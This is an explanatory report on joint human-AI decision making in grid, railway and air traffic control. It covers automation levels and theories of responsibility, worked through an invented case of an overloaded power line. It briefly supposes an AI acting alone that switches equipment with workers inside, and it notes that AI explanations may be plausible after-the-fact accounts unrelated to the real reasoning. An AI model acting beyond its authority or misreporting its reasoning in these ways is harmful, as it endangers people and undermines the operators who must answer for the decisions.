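# Joint decision making by people and AI systems: sharing responsibility, and the functions it requires beyond recommendations

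## What makes a decision joint, and not merely advised by an AI system?

In joint decision making, a person and an AI system both propose possible courses of action, examine them and check each other's proposals before one option takes effect. The person is usually an operator, meaning someone who makes decisions as part of a job, such as a power-grid controller, train dispatcher, pilot or clinician. In the more familiar arrangement, advice, the AI system computes a recommendation (an action or an answer), and the operator accepts or rejects it. The two can look alike from outside because the human may make the final decision in both, but they differ in how options are proposed and examined before that decision.

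Much of the recent work on the subject concerns power grids, railways and air traffic. In these networks, a local decision has effects far away, there are very many possible actions, forecasts are uncertain and time is short.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods argued that designers should treat person and machine as one "joint cognitive system" and judge the performance of the pair instead of the machine's alone. On this view, computers should help a person through the process of reaching a decision, not simply deliver solutions. Woods credited the concept to a 1983 paper he wrote with Erik Hollnagel.

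### An overloaded power line

Take an invented case, simplified from the problems that grid control rooms handle. At 17:40 on a winter evening a storm knocks out a transmission line. Its power shifts to a neighbouring line, which now carries 12 per cent more than its rating. The extra current heats the metal, the metal expands, and at 18:00 a protection device will disconnect this line too. Its load would then move to other lines and might overload them in turn. The operator on shift has three possible remedies:

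- Switching: reconnect circuits in a substation so that some of the power takes another route. This takes 3 minutes and costs almost nothing, but it leaves a town dependent on a single line until the storm passes.
- Redispatch: order a gas plant beyond the overloaded line to produce more and a wind farm on the near side to produce less. This takes 12 minutes and is expensive, and the relief lasts all evening.
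- Battery: discharge a large battery beyond the overloaded line. This works within a minute, but the battery runs empty after half an hour.

Each remedy has a last time to decide, the latest moment it can begin and still take effect before the deadline. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues compute it in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* by subtracting the action's lead time from the deadline. Redispatch must therefore begin by 17:48, switching by 17:57 and the battery by 17:59. An operator who thinks for ten minutes loses the option of redispatch without having decided against it.

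The AI system's data include a forecast that the overload will last about two hours. The operator has just heard by telephone that a repair crew is still inside the substation where the switching would take place, and nobody has entered that into the system.

### Who does what

A decision like this one has seven steps. Someone or something must notice the problem, understand it, generate options, predict the result of each, choose, act, and afterwards review how it went. Four arrangements divide the steps differently:

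| Step | Operator alone | System recommends | Joint decision | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Operator | System, operator or both | Both | System |
| Understand it | Operator | Mostly the operator, with the system's analysis | Both, comparing their pictures | System |
| Generate options | Operator | System | Both | System |
| Predict results | Operator, with a simulator | System | Both, each testing the other's options | System |
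| Choose | Operator | Operator accepts or rejects | Operator and system, under a rule for disagreement | System |
| Act | Operator | Operator | Whichever of them the rules name | System |
| Review | Operator | Operator, if anyone | Both | Human supervisor, afterwards |

Grid control today falls mostly in the first column. Mussi and colleagues describe engineers who have good simulators, with live and forecast data, but few automated assistants. They rely on experience to choose remedies worth trying, then test each one in the simulator. In the invented case, there is time for perhaps two or three attempts.

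Suppose instead that the system detects the overload, ranks the remedies and recommends switching because it is fast and cheap. The operator knows about the repair crew and rejects the recommendation, but is now back at the third step with less time, and the system's ranking still doesn't account for the crew.

In a joint decision, the exchange continues. The operator tells the system that the substation is off limits and proposes using the battery. The system simulates this and finds that the battery will run out long before the overload ends, so it proposes ordering the gas plant to start up and using the battery to relieve the overload in the meantime. The operator checks this plan against information the system doesn't have, such as whether the plant's staff have reported trouble that day, and agrees. The adopted plan combines two remedies, and neither the operator nor the system had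 it at 17:40.

A system working alone might have switched the substation at 17:41, with the crew inside.

A decision is joint mainly when both parties generate options, predict results and check each other's work. They do not need an equal vote at the end. Grid rules name a lead operator in advance, and in air traffic management the final decision typically rests with one person, as Mussi and colleagues report. Rockbach, Fuchs and Bennewitz (2025), in *An Approach to Joint Hybrid Decision Making between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, treat both parties as decision-making agents but note that high-level authority and responsibility often stay with the human. Whether the parties can share responsibility as well as work is a separate question.

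A person and a machine can also both work on a problem without making a joint decision. An operator could solve it unaided, then check whether the machine's answer matches. Woods called this a redundant system, as opposed to a diverse one, because the two decision makers duplicate each other's work. The operator has made a decision and compared it with another, but neither party has improved the other's options.

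Researchers often use the term "human-AI team" even when the AI system merely advises a person. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers that used the phrase and sorted the 54 studies in them by how the team members worked together. In the largest cluster, with 18 studies, one AI system assisted one human. The system contributed first, then the human, and only the human could make the final decision. A typical task was to label a photograph after seeing the system's label. The AI had an advising role in 32 of the 54 studies, and the human in only four. Hughes and Habli found no studies of negotiation, because the human and AI never deliberately held opposing views.

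The review's search left out papers on "human-AI collaboration", and one researcher did the coding, so the exact proportions are somewhat uncertain. Still, much of what is called teaming is advice, and results from experiments on advice may not apply to a dispatcher and an assistant who test each other's plans. Other clusters in the review involve a back-and-forth, or several members working together at once, but many of those studies use video games and simulated rescues.

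### AI4REALNET's three modes and its railway example

The European research project AI4REALNET develops AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include the French grid company RTE and the Swiss and German railways. *AI for REAL-world Network operation*, the project's progress report for the year to September 2025 on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, distinguishes three modes of operation. Under full human control, the operator decides and chooses what support to use. Under human-AI co-learning, the operator and the system work together and learn from each other. Under full AI-based control, which the project describes as "trustworthy", the system decides and acts.

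Joint decision making is close to the middle mode, co-learning, but distinct from it. Co-learning carries lessons from one decision to the next, so a system that was told about the repair crew tonight asks about crews tomorrow. A decision can be joint without this. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) allows for a system that learns independently of its users but still makes joint decisions with them.

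The project's clearest account of a joint decision concerns railway rescheduling. When a delay or a defective signal disrupts the timetable, dispatchers must reschedule trains by changing their speed, path or platform, sometimes within minutes, and each change can disrupt other trains further on. Mussi and colleagues contrast two ways of using AI for this work. In highly automated rescheduling, the system monitors trains and tracks, detects a problem, chooses a remedy and carries it out. Human supervisors review its performance and adjust settings, such as the delay thresholds or which kinds of train take priority.

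In the joint version, an AI assistant helps the dispatcher explore alternative schedules and can also validate a schedule that the dispatcher suggests. The dispatcher validates the assistant's schedules using operational priorities and circumstances that are missing from the system's data. Both constantly monitor the traffic, and both decide on changes. They do this in a continuous loop of exploration, which means assessing possible courses of action, and validation, which means evaluating those actions against the network's objectives and constraints.

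The railway account requires both the person and the AI system to explore options and validate them. A tool that generates schedules for a dispatcher to approve doesn't meet this description, because the tool only explores and the dispatcher only validates. When both parties can validate, both can object, and they could keep exchanging proposals while trains wait. They need a rule for when to stop exploring and whose choice then stands.

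Railway companies are exploring this design, but it is not an established practice. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real-world examples of people and AI systems learning from each other in this way are still limited.

Some arrangements fall between these modes. Air traffic supervisors divide the sky into sectors and split or merge them as traffic and staffing change, a task they now perform without an integrated support tool. Mussi and colleagues envisage AI doing part of this task at different levels of automation. At the lower end, the supervisor evaluates the system's proposed sectors, asks for explanations and adjusts the plan. At a higher level, called "management by consent", the system acts once a human approves. At the highest level, the system implements its own plan, and the human can only revise it afterwards. More automation on this scale does not make the decision more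 joint, because a supervisor who questions and changes a proposal takes a larger part in the decision than one who only consents to it.

### The aviation regulator's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a finer scale, set out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, which it published in March 2024 as guidance for companies that want to prepare for future rules. EASA starts from a model by Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) with four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. It then asks how much authority the human keeps, and defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

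| Level | EASA's name for it | What the system does | Operator's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports the operator's choice among options | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, under the operator's direction | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions, under supervision | Partial |
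| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts; the operator can override after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no operator involved | None |

EASA's boundary between levels 2A and 2B comes closest to the difference between help and joint work. In cooperation (2A), EASA writes, the system "works to help the end user accomplish his or her own goal". It follows a predefined division of tasks and gives feedback on what it does. Cooperation doesn't require the user and the system to share awareness of the situation, and communication between them is not essential.

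In collaboration, as EASA describes it, the human and the system "work together and jointly to achieve a predefined shared goal" and solve problems through a "co-constructive approach". They share situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. They can change strategy and reassign tasks in real time, which requires communication. EASA uses the common term "situation awareness" for ease of reading, but notes that a machine literally has only a "situation representation".

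EASA's worked example of 2B differs from the railway account, although the wording of 2B is much like it. In the example, a pilot and a 2B system descend an aircraft together. The system controls speed, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. EASA's general rule is that a task can belong to the human or the system, but not to both at once, so they divide the labour and each decides within its own part. Another EASA example fits joint decision making better. In it, a virtual co-pilot talks with the human pilot in ordinary language so that the two can revise their strategies and decisions.

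The levels indicate how far a system may act without approval, not how much it takes part in the reasoning. A grid assistant that proposed remedies, simulated the operator's ideas and pointed out their flaws, but had no power to operate equipment, would be Level 1B by EASA's criteria. That is the same level as a cockpit tool that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm. The model behind the levels helps to explain this, because it defines deciding as "selection from among decision alternatives" and does not separately represent generating the alternatives or reviewing the decision afterwards. A system's level therefore doesn't show whether it and the operator reached a particular decision together. Accountability varies even less than authority across these levels, since the human remains accountable for the operation at both Levels 1 and 2, including 2B.

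EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 in June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the operator may be at a remote site or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. The scale now also has a Level 0, which EASA (2026) describes in a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities as AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making.

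The draft seems to keep the distinction between cooperation and collaboration. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, explains 2A and 2B in much the same terms as Issue 02. It reports that "human-AI teaming", which covered both levels in 2024, now refers only to 2B. That would bring EASA's use of the term closer to joint work, though the essay is a secondary account of a consultation draft.

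### Functions that joint decisions require

A system that only recommends can work with a display and two buttons, but two-way checking between the operator and the system requires more. Four functions recur in the proposals. What-if exploration lets the operator try an action or event in a model and see the predicted consequences before deciding. Query answering lets the operator ask about the situation, an option or the system's reasoning. Critique is the system's evaluation of a decision the operator has made or is about to make. Rules of authority and time determine who may put a decision into effect, who may stop it, and what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

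The first three resemble forms of support that Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose for control rooms. In exploration, the operator investigates a matter with the system's help. Transparency includes explaining the system's assistance. "Animation" is their word for prompting the operator to reflect or contribute, and in "mirroring" the system shows operators patterns in their own decisions so that they can notice a bias. They cite GridOptions, a tool already installed in a grid control room, as a step beyond accept-or-reject advice because it gives evidence for and against several options.

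The rules about who may decide, and by when, belong more to the organisation than to its software. With the overloaded line, the operator and the system may still be comparing plans at 17:47, one minute before redispatch alone stops being an option. Someone must have settled beforehand whether the system may order the gas plant to start or must wait for the operator's answer.

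## What does it mean to share responsibility, and can an AI system hold a share?

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a party and an outcome, and an operator and an AI system can share some of them more easily than others. In a variation on the case of the overloaded line, the repair crew telephones the wrong desk, so the operator never learns that anyone is in the substation. The system compares the three remedies and recommends switching. The operator sees no objection and approves at 17:44, and the switching injures a repair worker. Who was responsible for the injury depends on which of these relations is meant.

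| Sense | Meaning | In the substation accident |
|---|---|---|
| Role responsibility | Having duties for which one must account to others | The operator must protect the lines and make sure equipment is clear; the maintenance department must record where its crews are |
| Causal responsibility | How much a party's contribution determined the choice or outcome | The system produced the options and the ranking; the approval and the misdirected call also contributed |
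| Moral responsibility | Being a fit target of blame or praise | Anyone who should have known about the crew and could have stopped the switching, if there is such a person |
| Legal liability | Being bound by law to pay, repair or be punished | Possibly the grid company, even if nobody there was at fault |
| Answerability | Being able, and bound, to give reasons to those the decision affects | The operator and the company, and perhaps the system's developer |

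Douer and Meyer (2019) conclude in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that a person can have a major formal role in a decision but only a small causal share in the result. The operator's approval at 17:44 was formally decisive, because nothing would have happened without it. But if the operator approves almost everything that the system ranks first, the ranking in effect determines the choice. The system may therefore be the main cause of a choice for which only the operator is accountable.

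A party can also cause harm without deserving blame. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) imagine a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, breaks a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she deserves blame only in a second version, where she drops the tube on purpose. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that moral responsibility always requires some causal involvement, though they interpret involvement broadly enough to include someone who ordered the harmful act.

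A person can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but Kiener thinks the driver would be wrong to dismiss the death as having nothing to do with him. The parents may ask what happened and what care he took, and he owes them a reply. An eyewitness could also describe the accident, but only the driver can give his reasons for driving as he did.

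The meaning of "sharing" also depends on the sense of responsibility. An organisation can divide duties, so that one department keeps a record of crews and the operator checks it, and a court can divide damages. But blame and answerability don't necessarily shrink as more people take part. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not "to be cut up, like a pie". If the operator and a maintenance manager both had a duty to make sure the substation was empty, each owes the injured worker a full account.

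### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known worry about AI and responsibility is that for some harms there may be nobody to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives on the basis of those facts.
2. An ordinary machine meets this requirement because its manual specifies what it will do. The operator can predict and control it, and so accepts responsibility for its normal operation. The manufacturer answers for defects.
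3. A machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Human supervision can't always make up for this. It fails when the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, or works too fast for a person to follow.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

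Matthias illustrates this with a vehicle on Mars that learns which kinds of terrain are easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision came from experience the vehicle gathered on Mars. Society already tolerates some accidents that are nobody's fault, and it spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias is concerned that learning machines will make such cases common, in tasks too important to give up.

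The fourth step matters most for joint decisions. Matthias considers a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and rejects the idea that an expert should verify each diagnosis. He argues that if an expert were always available, nobody would need the machine. That may be true of a remote clinic, but in a grid control room an operator is already present, and testing one proposed remedy in a simulator is much easier than finding a good one among thousands. A system that proposes options can therefore be useful even if a person checks every one. The point about speed is harder to answer, because at 17:58 only the battery is left and there is no time to check anything.

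The argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning in use. If a developer stops training a system before delivering it, the grid company can at least test the version it will use, although Matthias notes that tests show only how a neural network behaves on the inputs tried. The co-learning systems envisaged in the AI4REALNET project would change with experience, which would make them closer to the machines he describes.

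### Replies to the gap argument

Many philosophers reject this conclusion, including Tigard (2020) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. A common reply is that a person can be responsible for an outcome without controlling it at the time. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car when it hit her, but he may be to blame because he knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, knowing that such weapons sometimes kill civilians, is responsible if it kills civilians. The driver and the commander don't need to foresee the particular accident, as long as they could foresee that kind of accident.

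Nyholm (2017) makes a similar point in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* about a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. The user is responsible for the harm because they chose to use a device they can neither predict nor control.

I think this reply succeeds against the claim that unpredictability alone removes responsibility. 

The epilepsy argument gives less support for blaming the operator. The driver with epilepsy and the commander each decided to take the risk, but a grid operator on the evening shift usually did not choose the system, decide what data it would receive or set the staffing. In a workplace, the argument applies first to whoever decided to install the system on those terms.

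Lauwaert and Oimann also concede that a responsibility gap may remain if nobody could or should have foreseen a kind of harm, because the knowledge condition then fails. They add that a gap might matter less than people suppose, because a programmer who repairs the fault can prevent the harm from happening again, which is also something blame helps to do. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) and welcomes some gaps. He argues that some choices are tragic whichever way they go, and that handing them to a machine spares people the burden of having made them, provided that society accepts that nobody is then responsible.

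These arguments are more persuasive about blame than about answerability. A programmer can fix the fault in the switching recommendation only after somebody has established that the system had no data on crews, and why. The injured worker may be content that nobody goes to prison and still want to know how the injury happened. Part of the disagreement is older than AI. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) traces it to a long dispute about how far responsibility depends on reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude.

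### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

If gaps are possible, designers and employers need to know how to prevent them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer two conditions. "Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons and won wide support there before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin by observing that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to influence what happens.

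They build on a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines, which gives two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The people and machines together must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Had the facts been different in a way that mattered, the behaviour would have been different too.
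- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold him or her to account for those effects.

A system can give correct answers and still fail at tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly by looking for snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The grid system has a similar defect. It has no data on crews, so it would recommend switching whether or not people were in the substation. Even on evenings when the recommendation does no harm, the system fails to track a fact that matters. In the original version of the case, the operator knew about the crew and objected, and the plan changed.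 Together, the operator and the system tracked the crew's presence, which the system could not do alone.

Under tracing, a person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check beforehand whether the cockpit's systems will allow a pilot to do what safety requires. If the pilot reasonably relies on engineers and inspectors who did their work badly, those engineers and inspectors are responsible instead. Designers must make such checks possible.

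One person must satisfy both halves of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does: programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen in the control room if the developer's engineers know that the system receives no crew records but assume that operators look them up, while the operators know that they are accountable for switching but assume that the system has the records.

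The two conditions, tracking and tracing, are too permissive for joint decisions. Tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count, so a system might follow the company's priorities and ignore the operator's. One suitably informed designer is enough to satisfy tracing. An arrangement could therefore meet both conditions even if the operator, who has to account for the result, understood almost nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain how to ensure that somebody is responsible, but a fair arrangement must also enable whoever has to account for a decision to do so.

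### The human as the responsible partner

Nyholm identifies the responsible person by asking what kind of agent the machine is. A simple agent pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. A more advanced one does so within rules, and a supervised agent does so under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its conduct, and defend or change that conduct by appeal to principles. Nyholm classes self-driving cars and military robots as supervised agents. Because people set these machines' goals, watch their performance and can withdraw or update them, Nyholm regards the machines' actions as collaboration under human authority.

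He compares this with an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the adult planned the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary. On this view, a machine may do nearly all the work in a collaboration without reducing its human partner's responsibility.

When there are several human partners, Nyholm suggests finding the most responsible by asking who supervises the machine, who can start it, stop it or take over, and whose preferences it follows. He also asks who is best placed to observe it and who understands at least roughly how it works. Ownership and professional roles matter too. In the substation accident, the answers differ. The operator could have refused the switching, but the ranking followed the company's priorities on cost and speed, and the developer understood the system best.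 Nyholm doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among such people, and he accepts that a real gap in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a machine altogether.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that AI systems can be supervised agents but denies that this makes them collaborators, because he expects current AI to lack the capacities needed for acting together. He thinks people are responsible for using AI in the same ordinary way that they are responsible for using an animal or another instrument to get something done. This disagreement makes little practical difference, since both philosophers place responsibility on people. A decision can be joint in the working sense even if only the operator is a partner in the moral sense.

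A more serious difficulty is that the bank-robbery comparison assumes effective supervision. The adult understands the situation better than the child and can intervene at any moment. Matthias argues that people often can't supervise machines this way. In a joint decision, the system may have the wider view of the network, and part of its job may be to correct the operator. On Nyholm's argument, the operator is the responsible partner only to the extent that they can follow what is happening and step in.

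### Responsibility spread over operator, employer and developer

Kiener argues that the trouble with AI is too many responsible people rather than too few. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this answerability "strict" because it does not require fault.

In one of his examples, Carol designs software for a self-driving car and Dan owns one of the cars. The software speeds up in clear conditions but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had duties of care, so both must answer to anyone it injured. A smaller contribution may make the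 duty to answer less pressing, but doesn't remove it. Someone whose backup system would have caused the same crash, but never came into operation, doesn't have to answer for it.

Other theorists reject this. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, which a faultless accident does not. Kiener replies that strict answerability best explains what the lorry driver owes the parents, though he admits that this argument is not conclusive. A critic could say that the driver owes them only sympathy. Even if Kiener is right that several people can owe an explanation for an accident nobody is to blame for, he has not filled the gap that Matthias described, which concerns whom it would be just to hold responsible when nobody had control.

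When many people are responsible for an outcome, it can be hard to work out who is responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable, so several people were responsible. An organisation that uses AI can reduce this difficulty by recording what the system proposed, what the operator knew and who set the limits on both.

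The employer belongs on the list because it decides who has authority over a decision and who is accountable for it. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors kept the final decision and were accountable for it. The bankers and loan officers had to explain an automated system's approvals and refusals to customers. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which the worker remains accountable for an outcome after authority over it has moved to the system. The interviews show that this happens in ordinary workplaces, though 16 are too few to show how common it is.

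Devitt (2022), writing about civilian harm caused by military teams of people and AI, likewise assigns moral responsibility to organisations as well as individuals. Devitt argues that good people can do harm because their institution has forced them to make decisions from an untenable position, and that the public may then punish them for the harm.

### Can the AI system itself be responsible?

An AI system can hold something like a share of responsibility in two of the five senses. It plainly contributes causally. A procedure can also assign it tasks, such as raising an alarm when a line exceeds its rating, and engineers can check whether it performed them. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) observes that organisational rules can give authority to a machine's outputs even though the machine has no human understanding of its role. Rules can assign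 it duties in the same way. But a role in the full sense includes accounting to others for one's performance, which depends on answerability. Legal liability is different because legislators could in principle attach it to an AI system for practical reasons, without deciding whether the system deserves blame.

The best case for going further starts from Nyholm's own test. In 2017 he argued that a self-driving car was not a responsible agent because it could not discuss the reasons for its actions. An assistant built on a language model can have that discussion. For example, if an operator objects that a crew is in the substation, it can withdraw its proposal, explain what was wrong with it and suggest another. Nyholm defines kinds of agency by what an agent can do, so by his approach these assistants come much closer to responsible agency than a self-driving car does.

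A defender of machine responsibility can add that people already blame companies, which have no feelings of their own. Machines might also have feelings one day. Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a scientist who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with microchips that do the same work. If the person could still feel pain afterward, being made of silicon would not rule out feeling pain. They also point out that moral practices change, as the history of legal rights shows.

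The case against AI systems holding a share of responsibility starts with the purpose of blame and sanctions. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a responsible party must be able to be affected, physically or mentally, by other people's reactions, and that present systems can't be. Developers can retrain a system after an accident, but this is a repair that works equally well whether or not the system deserved blame. The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks, because a company consists of people who can feel shame and change their ways, and it has money that a court can take.

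Answerability is another obstacle, even for a system that talks fluently about reasons. Kiener's lorry driver explains what happened, but he also acknowledges his part in the death and assures the parents that he shares their concern for other people's safety. An AI system can produce the same words, but its developer may replace it next week, and people can then rely on the assurance only as far as the developer or the employer is willing to honour it. The system's explanation may also be a plausible account composed afterwards, with little connection to the calculation that produced the recommendation.

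On balance, the case against AI systems holding a share of responsibility is stronger for present systems. That case depends on facts about them that could change, so it doesn't prove that no machine could ever be responsible. For now, an AI system can share the work of making a decision and be one of the causes of the outcome, but people have to bear the blame and answer for it. Saying after an accident that "the AI was responsible" is accurate as a statement about causes, but it is an inadequate answer to the injured worker because it names nobody who can be called to account.

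### The standard for a joint decision

If people must answer for joint decisions, the arrangement should make that fair. Devitt says that blame requires a person to know the situation, be able to intervene, and have agency over the decision. Ignorance excuses only people who had no duty to know better. A driver with epilepsy who loses control and crashes can still be responsible, because he had control when he decided to drive. Similarly, an operator has control until the last moment when they can decide. Answerability also requires the operator to have reasons for the decision, and the fact that the system ranked an option first is a poor reason.

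Each function of joint decision making can help meet one or more of these conditions. This matching is the report's own argument and does not appear in the works cited above.

| Function | Condition it serves | On the evening of the overload |
|---|---|---|
| What-if exploration | Foresight, the part of knowledge that concerns consequences | The operator sees that the battery will run out before the overload ends |
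| Answers to the operator's queries | Knowledge of the situation and of the grounds for an option, and reasons to give afterwards | The operator asks whether the ranking allows for repair crews, and learns that it doesn't |
| Critique | Mutual checking, which exposes mistakes that neither party would notice in its own work | The system warns that the operator's plan would overload another line |
| Rules of authority and time | Control | The operator can refuse the switching, and has enough time left to order something else |

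The table includes mutual checking, although it is not one of the classical conditions of responsibility, because people are responsible for what they should have known as well as for what they knew. A second party that looks for errors reveals more of what they should have known.

Installing a function does not meet the standard unless the function works in practice. A simulation that takes five minutes gives no foresight to an operator with three minutes left. A right to refuse gives little control if the operator has no other plan. The functions also depend on one another, so an operator who has plenty of time but no access to the system's reasons can still only guess.

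Joint decision making that meets the standard does not protect operators from blame and may expose them to more of it, though on fairer terms. Someone who switches the substation after a clear warning about the crew is far more to blame than someone who was never told about the crew. When the conditions are missing, responsibility traces back to those who set up the arrangement. If the company allows twenty seconds for approval and provides no way to ask about crews, the operator can still tell the injured worker what happened that evening, but the company must explain why the operator had no real chance to prevent it.

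## Why is approving or rejecting a recommendation not enough?

An operator who only approves or rejects recommendations joins the decision after most of the work is done. In the substation accident, the system had selected the data, compared three remedies and ranked them before the operator saw anything. At 17:44 the operator could only approve or reject, and had little basis for doing either.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) uses a common model that splits a decision into observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting. An advisory system observes and orients, and often proposes the decision as well, which leaves the human mainly as a "safety checkpoint" at the end. An operator who took no part in the observing has little situation awareness. An explanation attached to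 the recommendation only partly makes up for that, because the operator has to work backwards from the recommendation to the situation.

Approving every recommendation can be sensible. Suppose a system is right nine times out of ten, and the operator knows nothing about each case except the recommendation. Rejecting one in ten at random would reject nine good recommendations for every bad one, on average, so the best policy is to accept them all. Telling this operator to be more vigilant would not help, because they have no other information to check. Rejecting a recommendation also takes more effort than accepting it, because the operator then has to find another remedy.

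Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that approval is only a formality unless the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually overrule the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Their paper is about scientific research, but these conditions apply equally well to a control room. They also point out that whoever controls which options other people see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it, as the grid system did through its ranking.

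### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Operators misuse recommendations through over-reliance, which means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several causes of each. People accept a wrong answer because the system seems authoritative, or because a long run of right answers has made them less vigilant. They reject a right answer because they don't understand it, or step in on tasks the system already does better than they do.

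Srivastava and colleagues tested whether showing people the situation reduces these errors. In each of two experiments, 90 people recruited online played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided ten times whether to send a probe down a proposed path. All participants saw six charts about the path, but some first saw the landing conditions: satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry. Participants recorded a decision, saw the AI system's verdict, and then made a final decision.

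In the second experiment, the system's verdict was wrong in 40 per cent of cases, always in particular weather, and nobody told the participants so. Participants accepted fewer of its mistakes as they saw more of the conditions and answered questions about them, but even the best-informed still accepted roughly four in ten of its mistakes. An ordinary approval screen may do worse, because it doesn't ask for the operator's own decision first.

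*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared this background information with explanations, partly using the same data. Participants made the right final decision about 70 per cent of the time with neither, and about 80 per cent of the time with either or both. But participants who had only the explanations deferred to the system slightly more often. Each explanation was a single sentence citing charts in support of the system's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong.

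The participants were novices who worked through scripted cases without a time limit, so the percentages may not apply to trained operators. But the experiments do support the mechanism, since people who had seen the situation for themselves were better at telling when to reject a recommendation.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to put a number on the human's causal share in decisions of this kind. The measure uses entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event whose result is certain has an entropy of zero. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

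H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let Y be the system's output, such as an alarm or an all-clear, and let X be the human's action. The human's share is then

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The numerator, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about the human's action that remains once one knows the system's output. If the output settles the action completely, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the human acts independently of the output, all of it remains and the share is 1. The numerator equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the joint entropy of action and output minus the entropy of the output. (The preprint of Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper gives the last term as H(X), which is a misprint.)

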